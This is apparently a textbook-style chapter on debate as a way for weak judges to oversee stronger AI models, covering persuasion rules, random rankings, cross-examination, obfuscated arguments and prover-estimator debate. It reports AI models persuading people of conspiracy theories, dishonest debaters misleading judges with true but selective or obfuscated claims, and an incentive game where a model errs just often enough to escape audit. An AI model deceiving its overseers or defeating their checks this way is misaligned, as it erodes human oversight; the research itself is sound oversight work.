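In the model, five facts bear on a question, and each independently has an equal chance of supporting Alice or Bob, so there are 32 equally likely cases. The right verdict goes to whoever has at least three facts on their side. Alice and Bob know all five facts, and the judge knows none. To make an argument, a debater proves that one fact is on their side. Debaters cannot lie, and they cannot raise a fact that helps the other side.

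The judge fixes a persuasion rule in advance, as in the single-speaker model. With time for three arguments, the judge could ask Alice for three supporting facts and would never be wrong. With time for only two, the judge looks for the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 cases.

If only Alice speaks, the judge faces the earlier problem of a speaker who can show two facts out of five. Accepting any two led to ten mistakes, and accepting only adjacent ones led to five. The judge can cut the mistakes to four by sorting the facts into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requiring both facts Alice shows to come from the same group. If she has at least three facts, two of them must share a group, so she never loses a case she should win. She wins wrongly only when she has exactly two facts and they share a group, which is true of four pairs.

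If both debaters speak at once, with one argument each, the best rule makes five mistakes, one more than the best rule when only Alice speaks. Under one such rule, the judge arranges the five facts in a circle and sides with Alice unless Bob names a fact next to the one she names. If Alice has only facts 1 and 2, Bob can beat fact 1 with fact 5 and fact 2 with fact 3, but he has to guess which one she will name, so she wins half the time. In ten of the 32 cases, the verdict depends on a guess like this and is wrong half the time, so the rule makes five mistakes on average.

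The judge does best when Alice argues first and Bob replies. Under the rule below, the judge makes three mistakes, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule in any of these formats produces fewer.

| Alice argues for | Bob wins only if he replies with | Alice wins with this argument if she has |
|---|---|---|
| fact 1 | fact 2 | 1 and 2 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 | 3 and 4 |
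| fact 4 | fact 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Suppose Alice has facts 1, 4 and 5, so she should win. She opens with fact 5. Only facts 1 and 4 would answer it, and she holds both, so Bob has no answer and she wins. If she opened with fact 1, Bob would reply with fact 2 and win. Now suppose she has only facts 2 and 5, so she should lose. Bob can answer fact 2 with fact 3, and fact 5 with fact 1 or 4, so he wins whatever she says.

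The rule gives the wrong verdict in three of the 32 cases. If Alice has only facts 1 and 2, she argues for fact 1, Bob can't answer with fact 2, and she wins with a minority of the facts. The same happens if she has only facts 3 and 4. If she has facts 1, 3 and 5, she loses with a majority, because Bob can answer fact 1 with fact 2 and either of the others with fact 4.

### Why the force of a reply depends on the argument

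The five facts carry equal weight and are independent of one another, but under this rule some of Bob's facts answer Alice's argument better than others. When Alice argues for one fact, she in effect claims the whole set in the last column of the table, and Bob refutes her by showing that one member of the set is his. If she argues for fact 1, his fact 2 contradicts her claim. His fact 3 doesn't contradict it, and by using it he reveals that he didn't have fact 2.

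If each fact had a fixed strength, then for any two facts, exactly one would answer the other. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the debate consistency principle and prove that every optimal rule breaks it. In the table, for example, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 answers the other. They prove the result by counting winning replies. Five facts make ten pairs, so a consistent rule needs exactly ten winning replies, one for each pair, but an optimal rule has at most eight.

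The claimed sets also explain why the judge must make at least three mistakes. Alice has five possible opening arguments, so she can claim at most five different sets, but there are ten ways to have exactly three facts. Claiming three facts lets her win in only one of those ten cases. Claiming two lets her win in three of them, but it also lets her win wrongly when she has only those two.

If every claim involves three facts, she loses at least five cases that she should win. If one claim involves only two facts, the claims cover at most seven of the ten cases, leaving at least three wrongful losses and one wrongful win. With two such claims, they cover at most nine cases, leaving at least one wrongful loss and two wrongful wins. Three or more such claims produce at least three wrongful wins. A claim involving only one fact produces five wrongful wins by itself.

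Giving Alice more ways to open removes the mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a rule that is never wrong if she may also concede a fact to Bob, which gives her ten openings, one for each way of having exactly three facts. The judge also makes no mistakes under a simple form of cross-examination, in which Alice may list three facts without proving them and Bob wins only by disproving one.

People may already judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it has improved in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to mention only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead of Bangkok,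 78% of 62 students chose Brussels.

The students might have assumed that schools in neighbouring countries improve or decline together. Another question therefore used expert reports on which of two television channels had better programmes on each weekday. The opponent cited Tuesday's report, and 69% of 58 students thought that Wednesday's report was a better reply than Thursday's. Glazer and Rubinstein's later article, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, adds a question about a band. When a friend praised the musician on the far left, about 66% of students preferred to criticise the next musician along rather than the fourth.

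The surveys suggest that listeners treat a distant reply as an admission that the debater had no closer one. But the surveys were small and the respondents were students, and people who simply prefer that debaters stay on the subject would give the same answers. The model shows only that the habit can be sensible when a debate is short.

A judge who works out what the debaters are doing has no reason to abandon the rule in the table. If Alice argues for fact 1 and Bob replies with fact 3, the judge infers that fact 2 favors Alice, because Bob would have used it if he could. Alice then has a majority in three of the four remaining cases, so siding with her is right 75% of the time. If Bob replies with fact 2 instead, the chance that Alice has the majority is only 20%.

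But the same debate has other equilibria. In a more natural one, Alice names the first fact on the list that supports her, Bob names the next one that supports him, and the judge draws conclusions from the facts they skipped. The judge then makes seven mistakes. To make only three, the judge has to make the better rule known so that both debaters expect it.

The debaters also have to be able to follow the rule, and the table is hard to put into ordinary words. Glazer and Rubinstein work out what happens when the rule can use only simple descriptions. If the facts lie in a line and Bob has to reply with a neighbour of Alice's fact, the judge makes five mistakes. In the capitals example, suppose the rule can distinguish only Far Eastern cities from others. Under the best rule with a reply, Bob must answer with a city from the same group as Alice's, and the judge makes seven mistakes. If Alice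 speaks alone and must present two cities from the same group, the judge makes only four. Adding an opponent can therefore lead to more mistakes when the rules must be simple.

### Measuring how much a debater could have said

The table works because the judge has a short list of facts and can say what each reply means. Heckett and Conitzer study debates with far more possible arguments. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. The politician recognises 200 historical periods and believes that 40 of them contain an increase. One side has 32 of these cases and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more.

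Two economists know every case, and each argues for one side. Each submits four supporting cases, and the politician checks all eight. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses immediately. Both can easily find four genuine cases, so the politician learns nothing when they do. If the politician had time to check nine cases from one economist, that would solve the problem, because only the side with 32 cases could supply nine.

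A judge who takes such a record at face value ignores how the debaters chose it. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this kind of choice, in which senders picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results suggest that selection, rather than concealment, is the main factor.

The politician can benefit from the economists' selection of cases by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. Suppose each case has a one-in-eight chance of meeting some public criterion. An economist with 32 cases then has a 58% chance of having at least four that meet it, while one with 8 cases has only about a 1% chance. The politician can therefore use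 the criterion to gauge how many cases each economist had to choose from.

A random ranking makes this measurement much sharper. The politician lists every possible submission of four cases for each economist, puts the whole list in random order and publishes it. Whoever makes the higher-ranked submission wins, provided its cases are genuine. Each economist should simply submit the highest-ranked set of four that they have, whatever the other does. From 8 cases an economist can make 70 different sets, and from 32 cases 35,960. The highest-ranked of all these sets is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it belongs to the wrong side is

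$$\frac{\binom{8}{4}}{\binom{8}{4}+\binom{32}{4}}=\frac{70}{70+35{,}960}\approx 0.002 .$$

The error is about 0.2%, even though the politician has seen four genuine cases from each side and learned nothing from their content. Asking for several cases at once greatly reduces the error, because the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of cases. Under the same rule, the error would be 8/40, or 20%, if each economist submitted only one case, 5.3% with two cases each, and 1.1% with three.

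If the economists know each other's cases, the politician can do even better by highlighting submissions at random. Each possible submission has a 0.45% chance of being highlighted, and a highlighted submission beats an ordinary one. For every pair of highlighted submissions, one from each economist, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win. If neither economist makes a highlighted submission, a coin toss settles the debate. The politician publishes all of this before the economists choose.

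The economist with 32 cases has about 162 highlighted submissions on average, and the one with 8 cases has about 0.3. If the weaker side has exactly one such submission, each of the stronger side's roughly 162 has an even chance of beating it, so at least one almost certainly does. Heckett and Conitzer show that the overall error is at most 0.000035, or about one in 29,000.

The highlighting rule works only if the stronger economist knows which highlighted submissions the other side has, and so can pick one that beats them all. The ranking rule doesn't require this knowledge. Heckett and Conitzer prove that without this knowledge, there are debates with the same numbers of options in which no rule can push the error below about 0.1%. The ranking rule's error is within a factor of about two of that limit.

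When debaters don't know each other's options, giving more arguments to the debater who should win can make the judge worse off. Suppose the debater who should lose has one of rock, paper and scissors, and the debater who should win has only the one that beats it. The judge can apply the usual rules of the game and never be wrong. If the debater who should win has all three instead, it no longer knows which one its opponent holds, and no rule can bring the judge's error below 1/6.

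In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) use empty space to measure how much evidence each side has. In their model, one debater wants the judge's estimate of some quantity to be high, and the other wants it to be low. Each has a separate pool of true findings. The judge averages whatever the debaters show, without allowing for how they chose it.

Suppose each debater has 100 findings, of which 20 are equal to 9 and 80 are equal to 4, so the average is 5. If the two sides get equal space and fill it as they like, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the judge arrives at 6.5. Cao and Sun instead give each finding its own slot, which stays empty if the debater withholds that finding. One side then fills 20 slots with 9s, the other fills 80 with 4s, and the judge gets the correct average of 5 without knowing anything about strategy.

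They prove that equal shares of such slots lead to the right answer when both pools are large and come from the same population. A word limit works more like the arrangement that produced 6.5, because a debater can use all the words on its strongest points.

### What these rules require

Finding the best rule for a particular debate can be very hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule avoids all mistakes is NP-complete, so most researchers believe no method can do it quickly for every large problem. For a single speaker with evidence, *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) shows that even finding a rule within a factor of nearly two of the judge's best is intractable in general, unless P = NP. The linear programme from the single-check model avoided this difficulty because it covered only two facts.

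Random rankings and random highlights make the search unnecessary if a low error is acceptable instead of the lowest. Computing a given rule's error is fast relative to the size of the problem, but the problem may be enormous. A rule for the minimum-wage debate, written out in full, is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

The best rule may also need to decide by chance sometimes. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, a rule that does this has an error of 5%, while any rule that always names a definite winner has an error of at least 5.6%.

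The judge must commit to the published rule. If the politician starts to favour whichever four cases make the better story, the economists will choose their cases for the story, and the verdict will no longer measure how many cases each had. In a debate with several turns, even a committed judge can't enforce every rule. Suppose Alice goes left or right, and then Bob goes left or right. If both go left, the judge can't tell whether Bob was copying Alice or would have gone left anyway, so no rule can reward one strategy and punish the other.

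The model also assumes that the judge has a prior over scenarios, meaning a probability for each possibility of who has which arguments. The judge can draw up the same random ranking whatever these probabilities are, but needs them to know how far to trust the verdict. If the split is 21 cases to 19 instead of 32 to 8, the error rises from 0.2% to 39%.

### When a model can argue for either side

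Both models assume that the correct side has more arguments. In the examples this is true by definition, because the right verdict is whatever most of the facts or historical cases support. If the economist with 8 cases were right, the ranking rule would give the wrong verdict 99.8% of the time.

An AI debater can also add to its supply of arguments. If the judge ranked pieces of text, a debater could reword one argument thousands of times until some version ranked highly, and the outcome would depend on computing power. Cao and Sun rule this out by fixing the list of findings in advance and forbidding debaters to split, repeat or replace them. A judge could fix a list of test results or published trials in the same way, but could not easily do this with free-form reasoning.

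Arguments that are false but pass the judge's checks do similar damage. Suppose the economist with 8 genuine cases can invent 22 more that the politician fails to catch. That economist can now make 27,405 sets of four, compared with 35,960 for the other side, and the ranking rule's error rate rises from 0.2% to 43%. With 52 undetected inventions, the wrong side would win 93% of the time.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can argue for false claims. Nearly 4,000 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when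 it argued against them. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant.

These conversations averaged about 13 checkable claims each, so the model did not run out of claims. The fact-checker rated 26.5% of the claims supporting the theories as false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. A judge who checked every claim would therefore have rejected a larger share of the wrong side's claims, but most of them would have remained.

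The result changed when the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for the theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against them lowered it by 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

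This gives some support to the assumption that true evidence favours the right side. But even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, the model chose true facts that suggested a false conclusion, and raised belief in the theories by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues conclude that whether individual claims are true may be only a weak guide to whether the conclusion they support is true. Their experiments measured persuasion in short conversations, so they can't show how much the full set of arguments favours one side.

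Models also differ in whether they will argue for a position and in how many arguments they make. When the same researchers asked newer models to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* found that, among four models acting as legal advocates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically made significantly more arguments than the other three.

 

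The number of arguments still swayed the verdicts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the advocate who made more arguments won more often before 15 of the 20 judge models. Such judges reward debaters for making more arguments, which a model can do at will. The ranking rule fixes the number of arguments at four and measures how many others the debater could have made. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques for much the same reason.

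Experiments give mixed results on how much being right helps a debater. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had AI models argue for assigned answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Arguing for the correct answer helped only when the listener was already very confident. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs tended to be rated higher in quality.

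In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant produced no improvement. Each debater had three turns and the same word limit, so neither could win by saying more. The judges must have learned from what the debaters said, since they could not tell from the format how much more each side could have said.

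## Letting the opponent choose what is checked

In most of the debates so far, Bob answered Alice with evidence of his own. He can also tell the judge where to look. Suppose Alice writes an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to hold, and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random finds the wrong one 1% of the time. If Bob knows which step is wrong and names it, the judge needs only one check.

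### Naming one step

In cross-examination, Alice commits to an answer and writes out every step that leads to it. Bob then either accepts the argument or names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

Critique often narrows to a single check more gradually. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Bob, the reviewer, says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function to show that it doesn't. Bob picks one line of her trace, which calls a software library, and says the library behaves differently. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the program runs on another version. The judge looks up the version number and decides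 the debate without reading the program.

Bob won't always find the error. If he points to the faulty step in Alice's argument with probability *p*, the judge catches it with a probability of about *p*, so detection depends much more on Bob's skill than on the number of checks. If *p* is 30%, checking nine more steps at random raises the chance of detection only to 30.6%.

The two-step argument from the single-debater model shows how much Bob's knowledge helps the judge. Each step was right 90% of the time, and no rule with one check could bring the judge's error below 9%. Now Bob chooses which step the judge checks. A sound argument always passes the check, and an argument with two bad steps never does. An argument with one bad step, which occurs 18% of the time, passes only if Bob names the good step. If *p* is the probability that he names the bad one, the error is 0.18 × (1 − *p*). The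 error is zero if Bob always knows which step is bad. If he guesses, *p* is 1/2 and the error is 9%, the same as the judge's minimum without him.

### How many bits the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads. It considers yes-or-no questions about an input of *n* bits. Two debaters argue for opposite answers and may write as much as they like. The judge reads some bits of the input and of the debate, choosing each one based on those already read, and then gives a verdict. The debate query complexity (DQC) of a question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the debater with the right answer to be able to force a correct verdict on every input, whatever the other debater does.

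Cross-examination gives an upper limit on this number. A computer can work out the answer to such a question with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her final answer is false, at least one gate's value can't follow from its two inputs, because a circuit without such a gate would have produced the right answer. Bob gives the number of that gate. The judge reads the number, then Alice's value for the gate and her values for its two inputs, and tests whether they fit together. For a question *f* with a circuit of a given size, this means

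$$\mathrm{DQC}(f)\ \le\ \log_2(\text{size})+3 .$$

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge needs about 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate Bob is pointing to and three to test Alice's work. A circuit a thousand times larger requires only ten more bits.

The debaters can also start at the final gate and take turns choosing which of the current gate's inputs to trace back, until they reach a bit of the original input. This resembles the game in which Alice and Bob argued about primes by repeatedly halving a range of numbers. The judge has to read every turn, so the number of bits read grows with the circuit's depth, which is the length of its longest path. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits instead of 23.

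The judge can't do much better than cross-examination. If the right answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. A judge who reads ℓ bits can look at fewer than 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates, since each bit read leads to at most two choices of where to look next. If that number is below *n*, the judge never reads at least one of the input bits in any debate, so the verdict can't depend on it. Tossing coins barely helps, since a judge who does so and accepts an error of up to one third still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

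Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main result is that a judge can settle a question by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* exactly when the question is in the class PSPACE/poly. A computer can solve the problems in this class with memory polynomial in *n*, given some advice that depends only on the length of the input. Debate with a judge who does a polynomial amount of work was already known to cover this class. To reduce how much the judge reads, Alice also writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in that record.

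The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look at a polynomial number of places. The judge's whole procedure therefore fits in a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the advice. The constant of proportionality matters in practice. If judging a million-bit problem in full would take a circuit of *n*³ gates, the limit is 63 bits, about three times the minimum.

These results measure only how much the judge reads. Alice may have to write out an enormous computation, and both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) had already shown that if solving a task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs only on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is.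 For example, a person could supervise a model that drafts contracts by reading a small, fixed number of sentences from each one. But the model must still produce a complete argument that a patient human could have checked in full.

### What the economic models assume instead

Under cross-examination the judge makes no mistakes, whereas in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate over five facts even the best rule gets three of the 32 cases wrong. The main reason is that Glazer and Rubinstein limit how much the debaters can argue, with each argument coming with its proof, while cross-examination limits only how much the judge can read and lets Alice make a million unproved claims. The mistakes disappear from Glazer and Rubinstein's own model if Alice may list three facts without proving them. The two approaches also measure success differently. Glazer and Rubinstein weight each case by its probability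 and minimise the average error, while a bound on DQC requires the right verdict on every input and uses no prior.

Cross-examination also needs an honest debater who can locate the error. The economic models make a similar assumption, since Alice and Bob usually know every fact, but these are facts a person could have observed, such as how a worker performed in two earlier jobs. An error in a long computation may take more work to find than anyone can do.

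The judge's check must also never fail. If it can fail, letting Bob choose the step can do more harm than choosing one at random. Suppose a sound argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge would wrongly reject ten of them because they look suspicious. A single random check hits one of those ten 1% of the time, but if Bob knows what confuses the judge, he can pick one every time. When Alice's argument has an error, she can likewise put it in a step that the judge is likely to accept. In Silva's model of noisy checks, neither side could choose where the noise fell.

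The judge can't make up for unreliable checks simply by doing more of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies a person who accepts a claim only if it passes every check. If the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only a 98% chance of passing one check and an 82% chance of passing ten. The paper also cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the verdicts built from them were unreliable.

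Bad verdicts can do further damage when models learn from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which debaters make at most *d* mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge gets *k* debates wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. If a learner is instead shown the answers directly, with *k* of them wrong, it can keep its mistakes to about *k* plus a term that grows more slowly.

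Finally, the truth of the steps must determine the answer. It does in a circuit, where the answer is whatever the gates compute, but in ordinary argument every step can be true and the conclusion still misleading. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters argued this way in experiments with people. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding to each round a claim about which answer the other claims support, so that the honest debater could challenge the inference itself.

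Ambiguous wording caused a similar problem, because a debater could wait to see which meaning was convenient. Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the model when it made a statement and letting the opponent question that copy, which wouldn't know what was said later in the debate. They called this rule cross-examination too. Kenton and colleagues dealt with another gap in the steps by telling a judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, since Alice might have made the theorem up.

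Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims the judge sees.

### Errors that nobody can find

The most serious difficulty Barnes and Christiano found was the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. An honest debater can show that it does with a quick test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and makes two claims, that there are no such factors below *X* and that there are none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where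 the factors lie. If they could keep answering such questions as the ranges got smaller, they could factor the number.

A debater can build an argument of this kind for any false statement *F*. Alice picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one is false, and Alice need not know which. She then splits each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, still with exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the single false one. Bob can be certain that Alice is wrong and still have only a 0.1% chance of naming the false claim, so cross-examination does no better than a single random check.

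Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side could answer the RSA example by explaining to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about physics questions, such as how an iceberg floats or what happens to a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had been using, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. An honest argument may also depend on dozens of claims all being true. In their examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too demanding.

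This leaves the judge to choose between two flawed rules. If Bob must locate the error, a dishonest Alice wins with an obfuscated argument. If Bob can win by saying that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument, including a correct one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would expose a false one. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if many of its claims were false.

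### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in the paper with the code-review example, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and no longer has to find the error. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's number is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that claim in the same way until a human judges the last one.

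Suppose Alice has divided a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that the whole claim is certainly false and that each part, taken alone, is 90% likely to be true. These numbers are consistent because he gives probabilities for combinations of answers, so he can say that exactly one part is false. Alice now has to bet against him. If she bets that 90% is too low for a certain part, she gains 0.1 when a human finds the part true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when the part is false. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she bets that 90% is too high. She can't win because she doesn't know which part is false, although the same uncertainty protected her in an ordinary debate.

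In longer debates, the rules also reward Alice for spotting that Bob's estimate for a claim disagrees with what his estimates for its parts imply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates whose errors Alice can't exploit by more than a small amount on average. To do so, he needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*) when she divides each claim into *q* parts. This term is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so she can divide each claim into only a few parts.

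The drawback for an honest Alice is that some of her correct arguments lose. If a claim is true only when all ten of its parts are true, a dishonest Bob can give each part a 90% probability and say that the whole claim is probably false. Alice can show only that he is slightly off about any one part. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. A claim that needs all ten parts has a ρ of 10, while a claim that needs the support of a majority of studies, and has the support of two-thirds, has a ρ of only 4.

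Stability also determines how strongly the rules reward honesty. With *d* rounds of division, an honest Alice's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), on a scale from −1 to 1. For three rounds this is 1/256 if ρ is 4, and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Bob's errors have to be smaller than this, or a dishonest Alice could earn as much as an honest one. The 2026 revision corrects a mistake in the original proof's definition of stability. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects Alice's claim even if it is true. Buhl and colleagues consider this safe, but note that the method would be of little use if this happened for many important questions.

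### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Li and colleagues found a simpler method that works for the same kinds of argument. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which of them are true. Bob first works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the parts. If it is more sensitive than a published limit allows, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he draws one part at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After *d* rounds, a human judges the claim that remains.

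In the earlier example, two-thirds of a set of papers supported Alice, and Bob had a one-in-four chance of picking a false entry. The general method replaces the even draw with the best possible set of weights. Give each part *i* a weight *tᵢ*, and let *B* stand for any set of Alice's answers that would overturn her conclusion if they were all wrong. The sensitivity is

$$\rho=\min_{t\ge 0}\ \sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such } B .$$

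Bob draws each part with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form one of the sets *B*, so their weights add to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ without knowing which answers are wrong. He only needs to understand how the argument fits together. Over *d* rounds, the human catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

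An argument that splits each claim into 99 parts, over three levels, has 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, one debate exposes a false argument at least one time in 64, and about 190 repetitions, each with one human check, raise the chance to 95%. This is a lot of checking for one question, but Li and colleagues prove that no method that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do much better. For an argument with this sensitivity at every level and no repeated claims, any such method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 checks.

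Their method also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. The guarantees hold for each question, not just on average over many. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best estimates depend on how Alice plays. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable.

Neither method works for the argument with 1,000 steps. Because a single error overturns the conclusion, each step needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 1,000. A random draw then finds the error one time in 1,000, as it did at the start, and under a limit of 4 Alice would lose even if all her steps were right. Li and colleagues think judges should distrust such arguments when each step depends on imprecise human judgment. That is reasonable for a survey of published studies but a poor fit for a mathematical proof, although a proof assistant,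 a program that checks every step exactly, can often replace the human judge there.

### When the critic raises false alarms

Bob wants to win whether or not Alice is right, so he is a sender with his own reasons for directing the judge's attention. This does no harm in a single debate with one reliable check. If Alice's argument is sound, the check confirms it and Bob loses, but he is no worse off than if he had stayed silent. His objections become a problem when one budget has to cover many debates, because they use up checks that other debates may need.

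Suppose a judge can make ten checks across 100 solutions, ten of which are wrong. If Bob challenges only the wrong ones and names the right step each time, the judge catches all ten. If he challenges every solution, the judge has to choose among 100 objections and catches one error on average. The judge then gains nothing from having a critic, even though Bob's objections still include all the true ones.

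*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that real critics make both kinds of mistake. They missed flaws in wrong answers and, less often, made up objections to correct ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows that false alarms can be a serious problem even when nobody is trying to win. Its AI overseers audited work that was flawed half the time. Seeing a detailed record of how the work was done reduced the share of flaws they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of sound work they wrongly flagged from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is seven more flaws caught and 105 more false alarms, so the record is worth having only if missing a flaw is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

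The simplest remedy is to charge Bob for challenges that fail. Let him gain 1 if the check confirms his objection, lose *c* if it doesn't, and get nothing for staying silent. If he believes that a step is wrong with probability *q*, a challenge is worth *q* − (1 − *q*)*c* to him, so he makes it only when

$$q>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With no charge, the opponent challenges everything that might be wrong. With a charge of 1, he needs to be more than 50% sure, and with a charge of 9, more than 90%. If a check costs *K* and catching an error is worth *V*, the judge wants to hear only objections with a probability of being right above *K*/*V*, and can ensure this by setting the charge at *K*/(*V* − *K*). If a check costs a tenth of what catching an error is worth, the charge is 1/9.

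Barnes and Christiano used a slightly different penalty. Their debaters could keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question, so a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. Debaters lost these points whether or not the choice turned out well, so the penalty also discouraged some correct objections.

Penalizing Bob for false alarms can make Alice less honest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which Alice gains from a persuasive wrong answer and Bob decides whether to audit her, knowing only how often she is wrong in general. If Alice were always honest, Bob would stop auditing to avoid false alarms, and she would start to cheat. If she always cheated, he would always audit, and she would stop. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with Alice wrong just often enough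 to make auditing worthwhile for Bob.

With the payoffs above and no other charge for auditing, Alice is wrong with probability *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 10% for a charge of 1/9 and 50% for a charge of 1. Punishing her more severely doesn't change these figures, because Bob responds by auditing less. Agarwal and colleagues also show that training may not settle at this equilibrium, and propose adjusting both models' rewards as the models' behaviour changes.

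The charge for a failed challenge is hardest on an honest critic who faces an obfuscated argument. If one of 1,024 claims is false and Bob can't tell which, he gives each a probability of about 0.1% of being the false one. Any charge above 1/1,023 of the reward for a successful challenge then keeps him silent, even though he is certain that Alice's conclusion is false. In prover-estimator debate, he could say that the conclusion is false without challenging any particular claim.

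## When competition makes debaters reveal more

In cross-examination, Bob responds to an argument that Alice has already written, but his presence can also change what she chooses to reveal. On her own, she may reveal nothing that helps. For example, the prosecutor's investigation produced sixty convictions in a hundred cases but left the judge right no more often than before. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends this kind of example to a user who guesses the answers to many yes-or-no questions, advised by an AI model whose objective is to get as many guesses of "yes" as possible. If the answers are independent, the model's best signal gives the user no more correct guesses on average than the prior alone. If the answers are related, the user can gain, but never gets more than 1.5 times as many right as with the prior alone.

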